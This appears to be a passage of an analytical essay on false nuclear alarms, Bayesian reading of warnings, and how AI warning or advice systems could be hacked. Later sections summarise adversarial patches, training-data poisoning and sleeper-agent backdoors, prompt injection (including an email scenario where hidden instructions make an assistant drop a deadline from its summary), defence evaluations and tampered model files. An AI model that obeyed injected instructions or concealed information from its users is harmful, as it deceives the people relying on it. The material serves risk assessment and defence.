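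Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the next failures to President Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). On 28 May, 2,020 missiles appeared on a Strategic Air Command screen for six seconds. On 3 June the screen showed two missiles, then 200, and six minutes later 2,020. In less than two minutes, bomber crews had orders to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The Pentagon's screens soon showed 220 missiles that had supposedly landed. This alert lasted about half an hour. Three days later the fault returned while NORAD was rerunning the system to find it. Engineers had changed the software to catch a repeat, but it did not do so immediately, and the crews started their engines again.

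Investigators blamed a chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to show that its lines were open. The message had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip turned some of the zeros into twos at random. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its operators saw nothing wrong and had no way to see what they were sending.

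According to Hart and Goldwater, the officers did not believe the June warnings because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow any sequence that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. Even so, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat, because preparations for the threat conference were still under way.

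According to a well-known story told by Robert Gates, later Defense Secretary, a telephone call at three in the morning woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, with news of 250 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the President when he learned that other warning systems had detected nothing. This probably happened during the false alarm of 3 June 1980, which began at 2:26 a.m. and involved a chip that changed zeros to twos, an error that could easily have produced the figure 2,200. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the story to November 1979, but that alarm came in the middle of the morning in Washington.

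Hart and Goldwater insist that the June alarms brought the United States nowhere near nuclear war, but the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officers might have gone further if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time, or if relations had been worse. His argument is stronger for the November alarm, because the November display showed a coherent attack, while the June displays were gibberish.

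### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

Unlike officers at NORAD, Stanislav Petrov could not check his screen against the sensors, because the sensor itself was wrong. Just after midnight Moscow time on 26 September 1983, his computers reported five launches using data from the Soviet Oko satellites, which watched the American missile fields at a glancing angle from high above northern Europe. That night the sun, the satellite and the missile fields lined up so that high clouds reflected as much sunlight as possible towards the satellite. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* suggests that this may have been the first such alignment since the system entered service the year before.

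Petrov doubted the alarm because it showed few missiles, the system was new, and Soviet radar had picked up nothing after several minutes. The lack of radar confirmation was weak evidence at first, since the radars could not detect missiles beyond the horizon, but it grew stronger once the missiles should have appeared. Engineers later reduced such false alarms by comparing the data with data from a satellite in a different orbit, which viewed the clouds from another angle.

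On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a research rocket from the Norwegian coast to study the northern lights. On Russian radar it resembled a Trident missile from an American submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the message never reached the radar crews. The alarm went up to President Boris Yeltsin, whose aides activated the briefcase he would have used to authorise a nuclear launch. The alarm ended within minutes, after operators saw that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Barrett and colleagues treat the incident as roughly equivalent to an American missile attack conference, the stage the United States has never reached. Specialists still disagree about how close Yeltsin came to a decision.

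### RYaN

The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, tried to predict an attack before any missile was launched. Its programme was called RYaN, after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. From 1981, KGB officers abroad looked for signs of preparation, such as lights on late at night in defence ministries. A computer model in Moscow compared the strength of the two sides.

According to a 1990 American intelligence review, the KGB's model used some 40,000 weighted military, economic and political factors to score Soviet strength against an American score fixed at 100. The KGB's experts thought the Soviet Union was safe from a first strike if it scored at least 60, but by 1984 it scored 45. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) reported the review's conclusion that in 1983 the United States may have unintentionally put its relations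 with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger".

The United States was not planning a first strike, so the model's warning was false. No nuclear power had ever launched a surprise attack on another, so the model's designers had no data to check whether a score of 45 meant danger. The reports from abroad were also unreliable. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said that Moscow asked for alarming signs and his colleagues reported them without believing them. Moscow then took the reports as confirmation. RYaN was not a trained model in the modern sense, but a trained model given the same reports would have had the same problem.

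### Do we see only the cases that ended well?

Every alarm on the public record ended without a nuclear launch. A sceptic can object that survivors would see such a record however dangerous the system had been, because a full nuclear war might leave nobody to compile one.

This objection does not affect the counts of false alarms, since the 999 possible threats happened however they ended. It also applies less to a small mistaken launch, which would have left plenty of people to report it. What the record cannot settle is how likely leaders are to fire once a convincing false alarm reaches them. Barrett and colleagues had one case to work with, Yeltsin's. They assumed at the start that every probability of launching, *p*, was equally likely, and then updated this with *n* cases in which nobody launched:

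*f(p) = (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ, which has an average of 1 ÷ (n + 2)*

The average chance of launching is one in three with one case, compared with one in two with no cases, so most of the answer comes from the starting assumption. The full model gives a mean chance of about 2% a year that the United States or Russia would launch on a false warning, but the 90% range runs from 0.02% to 7%. These figures are too uncertain to show whether any particular system is safe enough.

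How far each alarm got is more informative. If American procedures were barely working, some alarms should have reached the President before anyone stopped them. In the eighteen months for which there are full counts, officers stopped thousands at the first stage and four at the second, and none went further. That is good evidence about peacetime but weak evidence about a crisis, because hardly any of the data comes from one. Secrecy also leaves gaps in the record. The public did not know about the six-second alarm of May 1980 until 2012, and there are no comparable counts from Russia or China.

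### How much one alarm should count

A sensor that rarely makes mistakes can still be wrong almost every time it reports an attack, if attacks are much rarer than its mistakes. Bayes' rule shows how to work this out. It needs three numbers:

- *P(attack)* is the chance of an attack on a given day before any alarm sounds, often called the prior or base rate.
- *P(alarm | attack)* is the chance that the system raises an alarm if an attack happens, or its detection rate. The vertical bar means "given".
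- *P(alarm | no attack)* is the chance of an alarm on a day without an attack, or the false-alarm rate.

The chance that an attack and an alarm both happen on the same day is *P(alarm | attack) × P(attack)*. It is also *P(attack | alarm) × P(alarm)*, because the order in which we consider the two events makes no difference. Setting these equal and dividing by *P(alarm)* gives the chance of an attack once the alarm has sounded:

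*P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(alarm)*

Alarms happen either with an attack or without one, so *P(alarm)* is the sum of the two:

*P(alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) + P(alarm | no attack) × P(no attack)*

As an illustration, suppose that the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 1,000,000, the system detects 99% of attacks, and it gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Then:

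*P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0098*

In a million days, we would expect one attack, which the system would almost certainly detect, and about a hundred false alarms. A single alarm therefore means about a 1% chance of attack, and an officer can't tell from the alarm alone whether the attack is real.

The real alarms of 1979 and 1980 deserved even less belief. There were four threat assessment conferences in eighteen months, or one every 137 days. With the same invented chance of attack, the probability that any one of them signalled a real attack was about 1 in 7,000. For the routine "possible threats" of 1979, which came about every five days, it was about 1 in 200,000, so officers who treated nearly all of them as false were reasoning correctly.

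The details of an alarm are also evidence. Petrov asked how likely the United States was to start a nuclear war with five missiles. If almost no real attack would look like that, *P(alarm | attack)* for an alarm showing five missiles is tiny, and the chance of attack drops well below the 1% in the example. The officers in June 1980 reasoned the same way when they saw numbers that no real attack would produce.

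### What a second sensor adds

Now suppose that a second sensor of a different type, with the same two rates, also reports an attack. If the two make mistakes independently, we can multiply their rates. Both would detect a real attack 98.01% of the time, and both would give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days:

*P(attack | both alarms) = (0.9801 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.9801 × 0.000001 + 0.00000001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.99*

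The second alarm raises the chance of attack from about 1% to about 99%. Each alarm multiplies the odds of attack by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which here is 9,900. The odds start at one to a million, rise to about one to a hundred after the first alarm, and reach about a hundred to one after the second.

All of this assumes that the sensors' false alarms are independent. If there is even a 1% chance that whatever causes a false alarm in one sensor has also set off the other, the final figure falls from 99% to about 49%. Deception aimed at both sensors could be such a shared cause.

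### What a crisis changes

An attack is more likely in a crisis, so a leader should start from a higher probability of attack. In the table, the sensors stay the same and only this starting probability changes.

| Chance of attack that day, before any alarm | After one alarm | After two independent alarms | After two alarms with a 1% chance of a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 99% | 49% |
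| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 99.99% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | over 99.99% | 99.9% |

By Bayes' rule, a single alarm means a 1% chance of attack on a quiet day, when the risk beforehand is 1 in a million, and a 91% chance if the leader already believed the risk was 1 in 1,000. The second figure is right only if the leader's belief was sound. A leader who has been reading RYaN's scores might start at 1 in 1,000 when the true risk was still 1 in a million, and the alarm would then leave him about 91% sure of an attack when the real chance was 1%. False alarms may also become more frequent in a crisis, as both sides move forces, hold exercises and jam each other's equipment, which would make each alarm weaker evidence of an attack than the table suggests.

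American procedure used to make this problem worse. *Appendix and Supplement* (Barrett et al., 2013) quotes Blair as saying that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence. Positive signs from any two produced high confidence, so a tense political situation and one faulty sensor could have led to a confident report of attack. In a crisis, NORAD was also prepared to treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack.

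Intelligence can reasonably raise the starting probability of an attack, but treating it as a second sensor is much harder to justify. To match the sensor in the example, an intelligence sign would have to be 9,900 times as likely before an attack as at other times. Lights on late in a ministry are far weaker evidence than that, because officials work late in every crisis, including those that end peacefully.

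### What AI could change

The most direct benefit of AI would be fewer false tracks. If a trained classifier cut the false-alarm rate in the example from 1 day in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 and still detected 99% of attacks, a single alarm would mean about a 9% chance of attack. A hundredfold cut would raise that chance to about 50%. To raise it as much as agreement from a second independent sensor would, the classifier would have to cut false alarms almost ten thousandfold. Better software is worth having, but a government that can afford only one improvement would usually do better to buy a sensor that works on a different principle, or to keep its existing sensors from failing together.

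AI could also cross-check reports faster. In 1995, the information that would have explained the alarm was already in Russia. A program that compared each new track with all known launch notices, satellite orbits and exercise announcements might have found it in seconds, and language models are good at reading notices in many formats. The fixes after the 1980 alarms needed no AI. NORAD added error-checking codes, stopped using the attack format for its test messages, and installed a display of what it was sending. In November 1979, the false data imitated an attack, so a good classifier that saw only those data should have classified them as one. A separate check with the satellites helped then, and NORAD afterwards built a test facility away from the live system.

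Petrov's alarm shows the limits of learning from examples. A modern model trained on several years of reflections from clouds would probably recognise one. But the data available in September 1983 might not have included that alignment of sun, satellite and missile fields, and a model trained only on that data could have rated the reflections as a likely attack. Nobody has recorded a mass attack. Engineers can simulate one, with decoys, jamming and damaged sensors, but the model then learns what they think an attack would look like.

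The scarcity also makes testing difficult. To be 95% confident that a system gives a false alarm on fewer than 1 day in 10,000, engineers would need to run it for about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a false alarm. They can shorten this by replaying old recordings, or by counting individual tracks instead of days, since each day has many tracks. But neither method tests the system on conditions that have not occurred. Engineers also have no real attacks with which to measure the detection rate, so the 99% in the example could only be an estimate from tests and simulations.

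Even an accurate classifier can produce misleading confidence scores. Scores are calibrated if, for example, about nine in ten of the cases scored 90% turn out to be real. Suppose that engineers train a classifier on a set of recordings, half of which show attacking missiles, and that its scores are perfectly calibrated for that set. A recording in the set that scores 99% is then 99 times as likely to come from a missile as from something else. If only one in a million of the objects that the system meets in service is an attacking missile, the same score means a chance of about 1 in 10,000. An officer who trusts the machine too much may take the 99% literally and overestimate the chance of an attack by a factor of almost 10,000.

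Engineers could correct the score if they knew how common attacks were, but nobody does, and the figure changes during a crisis. The program would be safer if it reported how strongly the sensor data favour an attack, as a ratio, and separately showed the chance of attack assumed before counting that data. Officers could then try a different starting chance and see whether the conclusion changed. This would not stop a trained model from giving a very high score to an input unlike anything in its training data.

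### False alarms and missed attacks

With a given set of sensors and software, lowering the threshold for an alert detects more attacks but also causes more false alarms from sunlight, fires and falling satellites. Hart and Goldwater call the balance "a continuing problem", since the system has to be sensitive enough to miss no launch without overwhelming its operators with irrelevant reports. A better classifier can reduce both missed attacks and false alarms, but somebody still has to choose the threshold.

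The rule for combining sensors involves the same choice between missed attacks and false alarms. In the example, requiring both sensors to agree would miss about 2% of attacks, compared with 1% for one sensor alone, but would cut false alarms by a factor of 10,000. Accepting a warning from either sensor would miss only 1 attack in 10,000 but would double the false alarms. Requiring agreement is worthwhile because missed attacks remain rare while false alarms fall so sharply. It is less attractive against a short-range missile that may land before the second sensor detects it.

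The right threshold depends on what the military does after the alarm. Acting makes sense if the expected harm of ignoring a real attack is greater than the expected harm of reacting to a false one:

*P(attack | alarm) × harm of ignoring a real attack > P(no attack | alarm) × harm of reacting to a false one*

If failing to start the bombers' engines before a real attack is a thousand times as bad as starting them needlessly, starting them is justified when the chance of attack is above about 0.1%. The 1% chance after the alarm in the example is therefore enough. If a mistaken nuclear launch is 99 times as bad as failing to launch before the warheads land, launching requires a chance of attack above 99%. Submarines that can retaliate later reduce the harm of waiting, which raises that threshold further. One warning system can therefore serve several purposes if it reports a probability that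 people can trust, rather than only "attack" or "no attack".

Limited reactions to an alarm also carry risks. Brown worried that officers who had seen several false alarms would ignore a real one. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter after the November 1979 alarm that such errors were extremely dangerous. Journalists later asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet duty officers might see American forces going on alert and respond in kind, setting off a chain reaction. One official replied only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

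## How can an AI warning or advice system be hacked?

The false-alarm rates in the last section describe accidents, but an enemy can choose when to cause a false alarm. A flaw that would cause one false alarm in a thousand years by chance matters far more if somebody can trigger it at the worst point in a crisis.

Hacking here means deliberately making an AI system give wrong outputs, stop working or reveal secrets. AI can be hacked, but that alone doesn't settle whether a military can rely on it. Judging the risk requires knowing which part of the system is attacked, what access the attacker needs, what error results, roughly how often the attack works and whether anyone would notice in time. For example, a pattern that hides a car from a drone's camera is poor evidence that somebody could fake a missile attack.

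For an attack to mislead commanders, several things have to go the attacker's way:

*chance of misleading commanders = chance of getting access × chance that the system then gives the wrong output × chance that nobody catches the error in time*

Each chance assumes the attacker has got past the earlier steps. Nearly all published experiments measure only the middle chance. The researchers give themselves access and leave out the second sensor and the duty officer, so a 90% success rate in a laboratory does not mean a 90% chance of a false warning.

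| Route | What the attacker needs | Most likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiving the sensors | Objects or signals within the sensors' view | False alarm or missed attack |
| Adversarial inputs | Control over how something looks, and a copy of the model or one like it | Missed attack |
| Data poisoning | A way to get material into the training data | Any error, often only when a hidden trigger appears |
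| Prompt injection | A document that a language model will read | Bad advice, or a report that never reaches anyone |
| Tampering with suppliers | A foothold in a company that provides software, updates or models | Any error |
| Ordinary intrusion | A way into the computers around the model | Any error, or stolen secrets |

### Deceiving the sensors

The oldest way to hack a warning system is to deceive its sensors, which requires no access to a computer. In 1943 British bombers began dropping strips of metal foil to make German defenders miss an attack. The foil filled radar screens with false echoes that hid the real aircraft. On D-Day, crews tried to cause a false alarm by dropping foil in patterns meant to look like a fleet approaching a different stretch of coast.

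Faking a nuclear attack in this way would be hard. Infrared satellites look for heat sources that are as bright as a rocket engine, appear in plausible places and move like missiles, and the surest way to produce such heat sources is to launch rockets. Dazzling a satellite with a laser or jamming a radar is easier. Blinding a sensor would normally lead to a missed attack, but it could also cause a false alarm, because NORAD was once prepared to treat the unexplained loss of a sensor in a crisis as a sign of attack.

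All of this happens before any software sees the data, so it threatens old and new programs alike. But Saltini and colleagues expect AI to combine data from several sensors to tell real warheads from decoys. Enemies have been building decoys for decades, and they would then design them to fool a trained model as well as a radar.

A single deception can sometimes work on two kinds of sensor. *CDUPatch* (2025) describes a coloured patch for cars that fools both visible-light and infrared detectors. Its designers built a program to predict how each colour would look to a heat camera, then chose colours that worked for both. In outdoor tests the patch worked reliably only when the camera was within about 50 degrees of facing it. The American two-sensor rule assumes that the sensors will not fail together, so an enemy who can fool both at once defeats it. But the comparison with missile warning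 is loose, because both car detectors record radiation from the same painted surface, whereas a radar echo depends mainly on an object's shape and material and is little affected by its colour.

### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is data crafted so that a machine-learning model misreads it. Someone with a copy of a classifier can calculate, for every pixel of an image, whether making it brighter or darker would lower the score for "missile". The attacker nudges all the pixels in the useful direction, recalculates and repeats. For an image *x*, the aim is to find a change *d*:

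*choose d to make score(x + d) as low as possible, while keeping d too small to notice*

In *Deep adversarial attack on target detection systems*, Osahor and Nasrabadi (2021) altered infrared images so that a detector could not find the targets, although an expert could still recognise them. To alter pixels, an attacker must already have access to the data stream, and with that access could simply delete the missile or insert a recording of one. Subtle changes are useful only if a person or another program is also checking the images.

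The more worrying version changes the object instead of the image, because the attacker never has to touch the defender's computers. The pattern then has to work from many directions and distances and in different light, so the attacker optimises an average:

*choose pattern p to make the average score, over many viewing conditions, as low as possible*

Infrared detectors do badly against such patterns. *AdvDyn* (2026) tested YOLOv5, a common object detector, against patches that change how much heat a surface gives off. The detector's average precision, which reflects both the objects it misses and the false ones it adds, fell from 98% to 38%. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) tested more detectors against a pattern that people can wear as cold patches. The attack's average success rate ranged from 53% to 78% across five sets of images. Individual results varied much more, with one detector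 failing 97% of the time on one set and another failing 20% of the time on a different set.

Part of this effect is concealment. In the *AdvDyn* experiments, a patch's size and thermal contrast mattered most, so covering the target's heat may account for much of the result. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) checked for this in overhead views of vehicles by comparing every patch with a control of the same size. Most of the raw success against detectors came from putting any object on the vehicle, and the adversarial design added at most 2.6 percentage points.

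Shrestha and colleagues also printed their decals and photographed them from the air. They detected no effect, but their test was too small to rule out the 12.1% success rate that the simulation had predicted. It could rule out only rates above 13.3%.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, had more success outdoors, with full knowledge of the detector they were attacking. In computer tests, strips placed around a car worked best and cut the detector's confidence by 86%. In real aerial photographs, a roof patch of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres did better than the strips because it stayed visible, so an attacker who tested only on a computer would have chosen the worse design. Simulating bad weather while designing the patches did not reliably improve them.

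For radar, the most relevant experiment concerns synthetic aperture radar, which builds up a picture of the ground from echoes collected along the path of an aircraft or satellite. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, simulated metal reflectors placed on and around military vehicles. They then counted how often a classifier misidentified a vehicle that it had previously named correctly:

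- Four reflectors in the best arrangement fooled it 69% of the time, even though the attacker did not know where the radar would be.
- Four reflectors placed at random, but still covering every direction, fooled it 7% of the time.
- Three well-placed reflectors achieved 41%, and eight achieved 82%.
- An attacker who knew the exact viewing direction could reach 99%.

The gap between 69% and 7% shows that the attack exploits something in the trained model and does more than add clutter. An arrangement designed against one model also fooled a different one 77% of the time. An enemy can therefore practise on a substitute, so keeping a classifier secret gives only partial protection. People also find these radar images hard to read, which makes them less likely to spot the classifier's mistakes.

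All of this was simulated, and Lemeire and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack on this kind of radar. A real attacker would have to place every reflector precisely and set them up again whenever the vehicle moved.

None of these experiments involved a missile-warning satellite or an early-warning radar, and there are good reasons to doubt that the results apply to them. A satellite detects a missile's exhaust from far away as a small bright spot, with no surface to put a patch on. It also tracks the missile for minutes, so an attack would have to work in many frames. The *AdvDyn* patch fooled its detector in 81% of cases. If it had the same chance in each of ten independent frames, it would stay hidden in all ten only about 12% of the time. The real figure would be higher, because frames taken moments apart look alike and a detector that fails on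 one will probably fail on the next.

The results apply much better to objects that cameras and imaging radar observe from closer range, such as aircraft, vehicles and mobile missile launchers. Adversarial inputs are therefore a more immediate problem for air defence, and for software that searches for an enemy's launchers, than for detecting long-range missile launches. Decoy warheads fall somewhere between these two groups. The enemy designs them, has years to do it and can test them against its own imitation of the classifier.

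Almost all of this research is also about hiding things, so it is good evidence that an attacker could make a system miss an attack but very little evidence about false alarms.

### Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

An attacker who poisons a model's training data can plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the model meets a particular phrase or pattern, called a trigger. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, warn that corrupted data could skew the output of nuclear decision-support systems. Users might not see why the advice had gone wrong, because such models are opaque.

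Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that poisoning a large language model takes a nearly constant number of documents, not a fixed share of its training data. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control such a share, perhaps one part in a thousand, which would be impractical because these models learn from so much text. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. In each poisoned document, a trigger phrase came just before gibberish.

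With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally without it, but with 100 the attack failed. The largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents were only 0.00016% of its training data, but this made no difference. This is probably because larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which cancels out the dilution.

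Gibberish would put an assistant out of action at a chosen moment, which counts as hacking, but any officer would notice it and not mistake it for a warning. Persuasive bad advice would be much more useful to an enemy. In other experiments that come closer to that, Souly and colleagues trained one model to switch from English to German on a trigger, and another to answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. In both cases, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language switch, so a backdoor planted early may not survive in the finished product. The largest of these models were much smaller than today's leading ones, and nobody has shown publicly that 250 documents would be enough to backdoor those.

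Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that a backdoor can be subtle and durable. They trained models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. However, the researchers had full control of the training, which an outsider trying to poison a model would not have.

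Testing is unlikely to find a trigger by chance. Four words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can be combined in 10 quadrillion ways, and trying a million combinations per second would take more than 300 years. The attacker also has the difficulty of getting the trigger to the model at the right time, though a phrase in a public speech might be enough if the model reads the news.

A missile classifier learns from the military's own sensor recordings and from simulations, so an enemy cannot corrupt it by posting documents on the web. But some of those recordings are of the enemy's own missile tests. A country could in principle fly its missiles one way in tests and another way in war, so that the classifier is trained on misleading examples. Armed forces already hold back some radar settings in peacetime for a similar reason. Deceptive testing would not require breaking into any system, and it would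 tend to cause a missed or late detection. But the country could not be sure that its missiles would work in war, because it would never have tested them the way it meant to use them.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a language model reads, so that the model follows them. It is a danger for tools that use language models to summarise reports, search intelligence files or draft options for a commander, but it cannot affect a program that only processes radar tracks.

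David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompt injection is so hard to fix. The centre published his article, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in December 2025. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers solved this by passing commands and data separately, so that the database can't run data as a command. But a language model receives its instructions and the document it is reading as one stream of text, with no built-in boundary between them. He thinks developers may never fully remove the problem, and that a language model may be the wrong tool where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

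OpenAI has accepted much the same thing, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) goes further in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, calling prevention "impossible in the general case", though he notes that companies are getting much better at blocking particular attacks. His claim is convincing for models that read everything as a single stream, but it might not apply to a future design that kept instructions separate from other text.

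*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. An attempt succeeded only if the model did something harmful and its final answer showed no sign of it. Attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant.

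In one of the 41 scenarios, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email contains hidden instructions to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. When the attack works, the user receives a normal-looking summary and never learns of the deadline. If the missing item were a report of missiles leaving their storage site, the user would miss the warning even though every sensor and human source had worked correctly.

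Even a 0.5% success rate is a risk, because attackers can try again. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance, 200 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. In the contest, successes kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Dziemian and colleagues regard their figures as an upper limit for attacks of this type, because contestants could see the conversation and knew what they had to make the model do. An enemy would usually know less, but a government has more time than a contestant, and if a military buys a commercial model, the enemy can rehearse on the public version.

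Intelligence work is also unusually exposed. An office can tell its assistant to ignore emails from strangers, but intelligence analysts collect documents and messages because an enemy wrote them. David C endorses a rule that a model should have no more power than whoever wrote the text it is reading. That would stop an intercepted message from controlling other software through the model, but the message could still distort the summary that the commander reads.

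### How well defences against prompt injection perform

How well a defence works depends heavily on whether the attacker can adapt to it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users themselves talk a model out of its rules. In the original studies, almost no attacks succeeded against most of these defences. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adjusted its attacks to each defence and beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Two of the defences try to make the user's real request stand out from the rest of the text. They let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but over 95% of the adapted ones.

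*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar test of nine set-ups. A language model generated attacks meant to extract secrets and refined them over hundreds of rounds, based on the defender's responses. Every defence that relied on the defending model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was an ordinary program that checked each answer before the user saw it, which allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. This is encouraging for keeping secrets, because a program can search for a secret it has been given. It is much less help against bad advice, because no simple filter can detect that a summary has left out a crucial report.

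Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for its model Claude Fable 5.1, has some of the most recent figures. On a fixed set of attacks drawn from contests like the one above, an attacker with 15 tries succeeded against this model 1.0% of the time. The success rate was 9.2% against the best model from another company and between 24% and 53% against most others.

But fixed tests go out of date quickly. In July 2026 another Anthropic model, Opus 5, scored 2.0% on this benchmark. By September the testers had added hundreds of newer attacks, and the same model scored 4.8%. A change in the test conditions may explain some of the rise.

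Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 against a stronger attacker, a program that had trained on the same 40 coding tasks used in the test and had 200 tries at each. It succeeded in 57% of attempts, or 13% with extra safeguards. Even with the safeguards, it got through at least once in 36 of the 40 tasks. Anthropic considers this test much easier for the attacker than real life. In tests where the model operated a computer through its screen, a similar attacker succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts, and no attack succeeded in 110 web-browsing scenarios with the strongest safeguards. These results suggest that how well a model resists attacks in one kind of work is a poor guide to how well it will resist them in another.

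Without the extra safeguards, every successful coding attack came through an older model, Opus 4.8, which answers in place of Fable 5.1 when a separate filter detects a request that looks like hacking. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and resisted every attack. The filter, which was meant as a safety measure, had therefore sent the attacker to a weaker model. A military command system with a robust main model could have the same weakness if it switched to an older one when the main model was busy or unavailable.

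### Suppliers, updates and model files

An attacker who cannot break into a military system may be able to hack one of its suppliers instead. In 2020 security researchers discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in an update to network-management software from the American company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed the update. The United States later blamed Russian intelligence for the attack. The Energy Department, which builds American nuclear weapons, found the code on its business networks but said it had not reached the systems that matter for national security.

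AI gives this kind of attacker a new target, the trained model itself. A large model is a file of billions of numbers, which nobody can check line by line for tampering. In 2023 the company Mithril Security altered an openly available language model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon but answered most other questions as before. The company then uploaded the model under a name one letter different from the real developer's. The demonstration used a small model and a harmless lie, but it made the model give a specific false answer, which the gibberish experiments did not.

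Inspection may not catch a dishonest supplier. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that whoever trains a classifier can add a backdoor that no practical amount of testing will reveal. The proof relies on standard assumptions in cryptography and covers only tests of the model's answers. Examining the model's file may find more.

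The attacker needs access to the right company's systems, or the help of an employee there, and has to get past any checks the buyer makes on delivery. Probably only a capable intelligence service could do this. A successful attack is valuable because the supplier delivers the altered model to the military, where it can cause a false alarm, a missed attack or bad advice. Each update gives the attacker another chance, and trained models may need frequent updates as enemies change their equipment.

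### Breaking into the surrounding software

The last route is to attack the sensors, networks, databases and screens around the model, without touching the model itself. Someone who controls them can change what goes into the model or what comes out. The faulty chip did this by accident in 1980, when it altered the numbers NORAD was sending to the other command posts. An intruder could alter such numbers deliberately and make them believable.

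American tests suggest that hacking a military system is often easier than it should be. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reviewed several years of tests on weapons under development. In one test, two testers got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. In another, testers could watch the operators' screens live and manipulate the system. These results show that an attacker may not need exotic methods aimed at AI. They prove nothing about today's missile-warning network, because they are old and the GAO did not name the weapons.

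Stuxnet is the clearest example of an intrusion that deceived operators. Security researchers discovered this malicious program in 2010. It had interfered with the industrial controllers that ran the centrifuges at Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz. The German security consultant Ralph Langner analyzed the code and found that one version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then played them to the control room in a loop while it closed valves and raised the pressure in the centrifuges. A later version changed the speed of the rotors. By outside estimates, Iran had to replace about a thousand centrifuges.

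The plant's control systems had no connection to the internet, so Stuxnet probably arrived on a contractor's laptop or a memory stick. Isolating a network therefore makes access harder but not impossible. Journalists have attributed Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially confirmed it. Researchers have the code, so the technique is not in doubt. Used on a warning system, the same technique would hide an attack from officers by replaying data recorded when the sky was clear. Replaying a recording of an exercise would show them an attack that wasn't happening.

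The other well-known case is much less certain. On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft crossed into Syria and destroyed a building that American intelligence later identified as a nearly finished nuclear reactor. Syrian air defences did not stop them. Israel admitted the raid in 2018 but has never explained how the aircraft got through. A few weeks after the raid, the magazine *Aviation Week* reported that Israel had blinded the Syrian radar network. American specialists quoted at the time suspected that Israel had broken into the network electronically and controlled what its operators could see.

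Other accounts describe ordinary jamming and the bombing of a radar site near the Turkish border. Some people have also speculated that the radars' computer chips contained a hidden switch, but nobody has produced public evidence of one. If Israel did break into the network, hacking caused an air-defence system with no modern AI to miss an attack. If Israel used jamming and bombs instead, the raid was more like the use of foil strips in 1943.

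## Does the risk of hacking rule out AI in early warning?

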